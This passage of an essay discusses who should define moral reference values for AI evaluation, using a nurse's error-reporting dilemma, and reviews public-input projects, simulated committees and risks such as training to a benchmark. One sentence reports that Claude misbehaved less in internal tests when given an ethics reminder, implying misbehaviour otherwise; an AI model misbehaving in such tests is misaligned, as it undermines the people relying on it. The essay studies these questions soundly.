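Ethicists are good at noticing considerations that others overlook, but they have no special right to decide what risks patients should accept, and they often disagree. Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* describes talks with scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. The company hopes the talks will inform Claude's constitution and which behaviours Anthropic tests, but it hasn't given the participants a vote. One session led to an experiment in which Claude could call up a reminder of its ethical commitments while working. Claude misbehaved markedly less in several internal tests, although Anthropic doesn't yet know whether the reminder or the pause to call it up made the difference. This suggests experts may be more useful for proposing what to test than for voting on verdicts.

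**Affected people** know things that outsiders don't, such as what really happens to a nurse who files a report. They also have a stake in the result, since nurses are punished for reported errors and patients suffer the consequences of unreported ones. A panel made up only of nurses would be judging people for errors they may later face punishment for themselves. Mixing the groups doesn't solve this, because the result then depends on the proportion of each group, as it did with the two countries.

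A **representative sample** gives everyone in a population a roughly equal chance of taking part, so it has the best claim to speak for the public. But most of its members will know little about hospitals. **Deliberating citizens** are meant to fix this. The council that Tech Policy Press describes would have 100 representative members, who would get a three-month briefing on AI and then serve for two years. Experts from government and industry would write the briefing, which would give them a lot of influence over what the council thinks. Hospital managers would have the same influence over a panel on the nurse's case if they supplied the facts.

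Deliberation is also slow, and only a few people can take part in any one discussion. The campaign Citizens' Track on AI calls for community assemblies and global citizen deliberation to be central to international AI governance. *Habermolt* (2026) instead describes a website where AI agents deliberate on behalf of their users. That could include far more people, but it would be an odd source for a reference because AI models would help write the standard for judging AI models.

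### What happened when researchers asked the public

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) made the best-known early attempt to collect a wide range of views, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. In late 2023, they recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, including samples designed to represent the UK and the US. The participants described their values, then had 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and rated the replies. All of them spoke English and worked through an online platform, and the sample still overrepresented white, Western and educated people.

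Most participants wanted factual and helpful models. They agreed much less about whether a model should share their values. The average importance rating for this was 54 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 26. The preferences they stated in the survey were only weakly related to what they valued in actual conversations. The task design may explain part of this mismatch, but the mismatch is a good reason to show a reference panel concrete cases instead of asking about principles. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) has since added another dataset, intended to include more people's views. It does not recommend that models follow every preference in the dataset.

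Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, went further and trained a model on what the public wanted. About 1,000 US adults proposed principles for a chatbot and voted on each other's proposals. To keep a majority from overriding the minority, the team sorted voters into two groups by how they had voted. They then scored each proposal by its *group-aware consensus*, which is the share of one group that agreed multiplied by the share of the other that agreed.

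In an invented example, 95% of a group of 700 people and 40% of a group of 300 agree that AI should tell nurses to report every error. Overall, 78.5% agree, but the group-aware consensus is only 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38, so the proposal would miss the team's cut-off of about 0.72. Even if everyone who disagreed supported the opposite proposal, it would score only 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.03. The rule thus gives the smaller group something like a veto, but it doesn't get that group's own view into the constitution. It is a good way to find principles that both groups can accept, but it can't supply a value for a case that divides them.

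The public's constitution shared about half its ideas with Anthropic's but put more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. The model trained on it showed less social bias than the one trained on Anthropic's in all nine areas tested, and was as good at mathematics and language. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes this as a step towards more democratic AI. But Huang and colleagues didn't decide what a model should do when two principles conflict, as they do in the nurse's case.

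OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the US, ranked possible replies to sensitive questions. An AI model ranked the same replies according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models, and agreed with people about 80% of the time. This model had already been trained on human preference data, which may have raised the agreement. OpenAI adopted some of the changes the results suggested, postponed others and rejected the rest. It didn't check the final wording with participants, and it acknowledges that no single default will satisfy everyone.

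In these projects, the public gave advice and someone else made the decisions. Beltoft and colleagues propose giving the decisions to a joint committee of citizens and developers. They simulated a 50-member committee and 1,000 citizens, some of them malicious, meaning that they tried to get harmful principles adopted. With half the seats reserved for developers, the process withstood them until they made up more than 55% of citizens. When they made up at least three quarters, the committee needed far more developers to keep harmful principles out. The simulation assumed that developers are never malicious, which made that result almost inevitable. It also gave each principle a hidden label of "harmful" or "not harmful" that honest members usually recognised, but a real panel judging a contested question would have no such label to find.

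### What could go wrong if a standard succeeds

A reference that few people use can't do much damage. One that governments and hospitals require could do a lot.

Most obviously, it could count minority views as errors, such as that of the 38% of nurses on the sample certificate who chose "may stay silent". Publishing the full split helps, and so does a measure like KL divergence that penalises models for ignoring a minority. But neither helps small groups within the panel. If nurses of a particular faith make up 2% of the profession, a sample of 400 will include about eight of them. If four of the eight chose "may stay silent", the share among all such nurses could be anywhere from about 22% to 78%. The producer would have to survey more of them to say anything useful.

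Precise figures can also give a false impression of certainty. A reader might take "62%, give or take 5" as the probability that the nurse must report the error. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* recommends publishing how far evaluators disagree and why, without averaging unresolved disagreements. This makes the result harder to misread, but also harder to use for anyone choosing a model on a deadline.

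**Training to the reference** is a harder problem. Once contracts depend on a score, developers will train their models to raise it. To some extent that is the purpose of a standard, just as a manufacturer adjusts its scales to match a reference weight. But if the score rewards majority answers, every model will learn to say "must report", and nurses who might have heard different advice from different models will hear the same advice from all of them.

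Models may already be more uniform than people. *Crocodile Tears*, a December 2025 working paper by Hubbard, Kidd and Stupu from Harvard's Allen Lab, gave four models difficult choices, such as whether a company should spend its money on worker safety or on reducing pollution. People tend to split about evenly on these choices. The models rated them as difficult but picked the first option in 52 of 60 trials. This may partly reflect a tendency to choose whatever comes first, because the models also preferred the first option by 26 to 3 when neither option involved a deeply held moral value. Still, a standard that rewarded majority answers would push models further toward uniformity. Several references with full distributions would at least give developers more than one target.

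People's own views may then follow the models. Suppose the share of nurses who choose "must report" rises from 62% to 75% after two years of AI advice. The producer would update the certificate, and developers would train their models to the new value. Nobody could easily tell whether nurses had changed their minds on reflection or picked up the answer from the models. Surveying some nurses who don't use AI advice would help, provided such nurses can still be found.

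A similar thing could happen if people mistake the agreed value for the moral truth. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) reports an experiment in which people judged a dilemma and then learned, for example, how many members of a Reddit forum agreed with them, which affected their judgments. An official percentage could carry more weight than a forum's. In interviews for *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), one participant accepted that an AI model knew more about morality than they did, while another thought AI wasn't yet ready for such questions. Printing "morally correct answer: not assigned" on the certificate is only a partial remedy, because most nurses will see the model's advice but not the certificate. The model itself could also tell them that nurses disagree.

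### Badges instead of scores

Hubbard and colleagues would replace single benchmark scores with badges. A model would earn a separate badge for each general ability, after tests in several different situations. One badge might show that a model recognises when a question has no easy answer, and another that its advice fits its stated values. Hospitals could then require particular badges for particular uses.

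This would make it harder for a good average to obscure a model's serious weakness. A hospital could also require the abilities it needs without ranking every model. But someone still has to decide what a model must do to earn each badge, and that requires a reference. A badge also doesn't show the uncertainty in a score. If the pass mark were 0.75, then of the two models from the uncertainty budget, the one that scored 0.78 would get the badge and the one that scored 0.72 would not, even though the test couldn't establish which was better. Badges would work best for abilities that models either clearly have or clearly lack, with the underlying results and uncertainties published alongside.

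### Revision, dissent and withdrawal

Whoever runs a reference also needs rules for changing it. Beltoft and colleagues suggest some for constitutions that would also suit reference cases. They would mark each principle as *settled*, *contested* or *underdetermined*. The rule that the nurse must not alter the chart would be settled, and whether the nurse must report the error would be contested. An underdetermined question is one the drafters deliberately leave open, such as which country's reporting law applies.

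A case counts as contested only if the disagreement about it persists after informed discussion, concerns values rather than facts, and is shared by a group rather than held by individuals. The text then includes the minority's position, with the same standing as the majority's. The same committee writes both, because a different body might write the minority text less well. The minority should probably be allowed to approve its version as well. Requiring a group limits the workload, but it would have excluded the first person to object to a practice that everyone else accepted. A producer could publish objections from individuals without changing the status of the case.

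The number of objections can itself be a problem. When malicious citizens in the simulation flooded the committee with false claims of disagreement, the committee recognised only 46% of the genuine claims on average. Even with no malicious citizens, 465 items were still waiting at the end. A producer would need enough staff to read the objections, and perhaps a limit on how many each group can file.

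The table adapts these ideas to the nurse's case and adds rules for withdrawal. All of it is a proposal.

| Event | What the producer does |
|---|---|
| The two-year review is due | Repeats the survey, publishes a new version and keeps the old one public. Evaluators name the version they used |
| Patients object that the text ignores their interest in knowing about the error | Publishes the objection and a reply, and considers a separate reference for patients |
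| The text of the case leaks | Withdraws the case but keeps the rest of the batch |
| The law starts to require nurses to report all errors | Suspends the value until a new survey, because nurses answered under different rules |
| Supervisors pressured nurses to choose "must report" | Withdraws every value from that survey and notifies everyone who used them |

The producer shouldn't make the final decision on withdrawal, since it stands to lose money and reputation. A separate body that includes nurses and patients could have the power to order it. Withdrawn values should stay public with a warning and the reason, so people can find out which models a hospital approved because of them. The hospital would then have to retest those models before relying on them for further advice.
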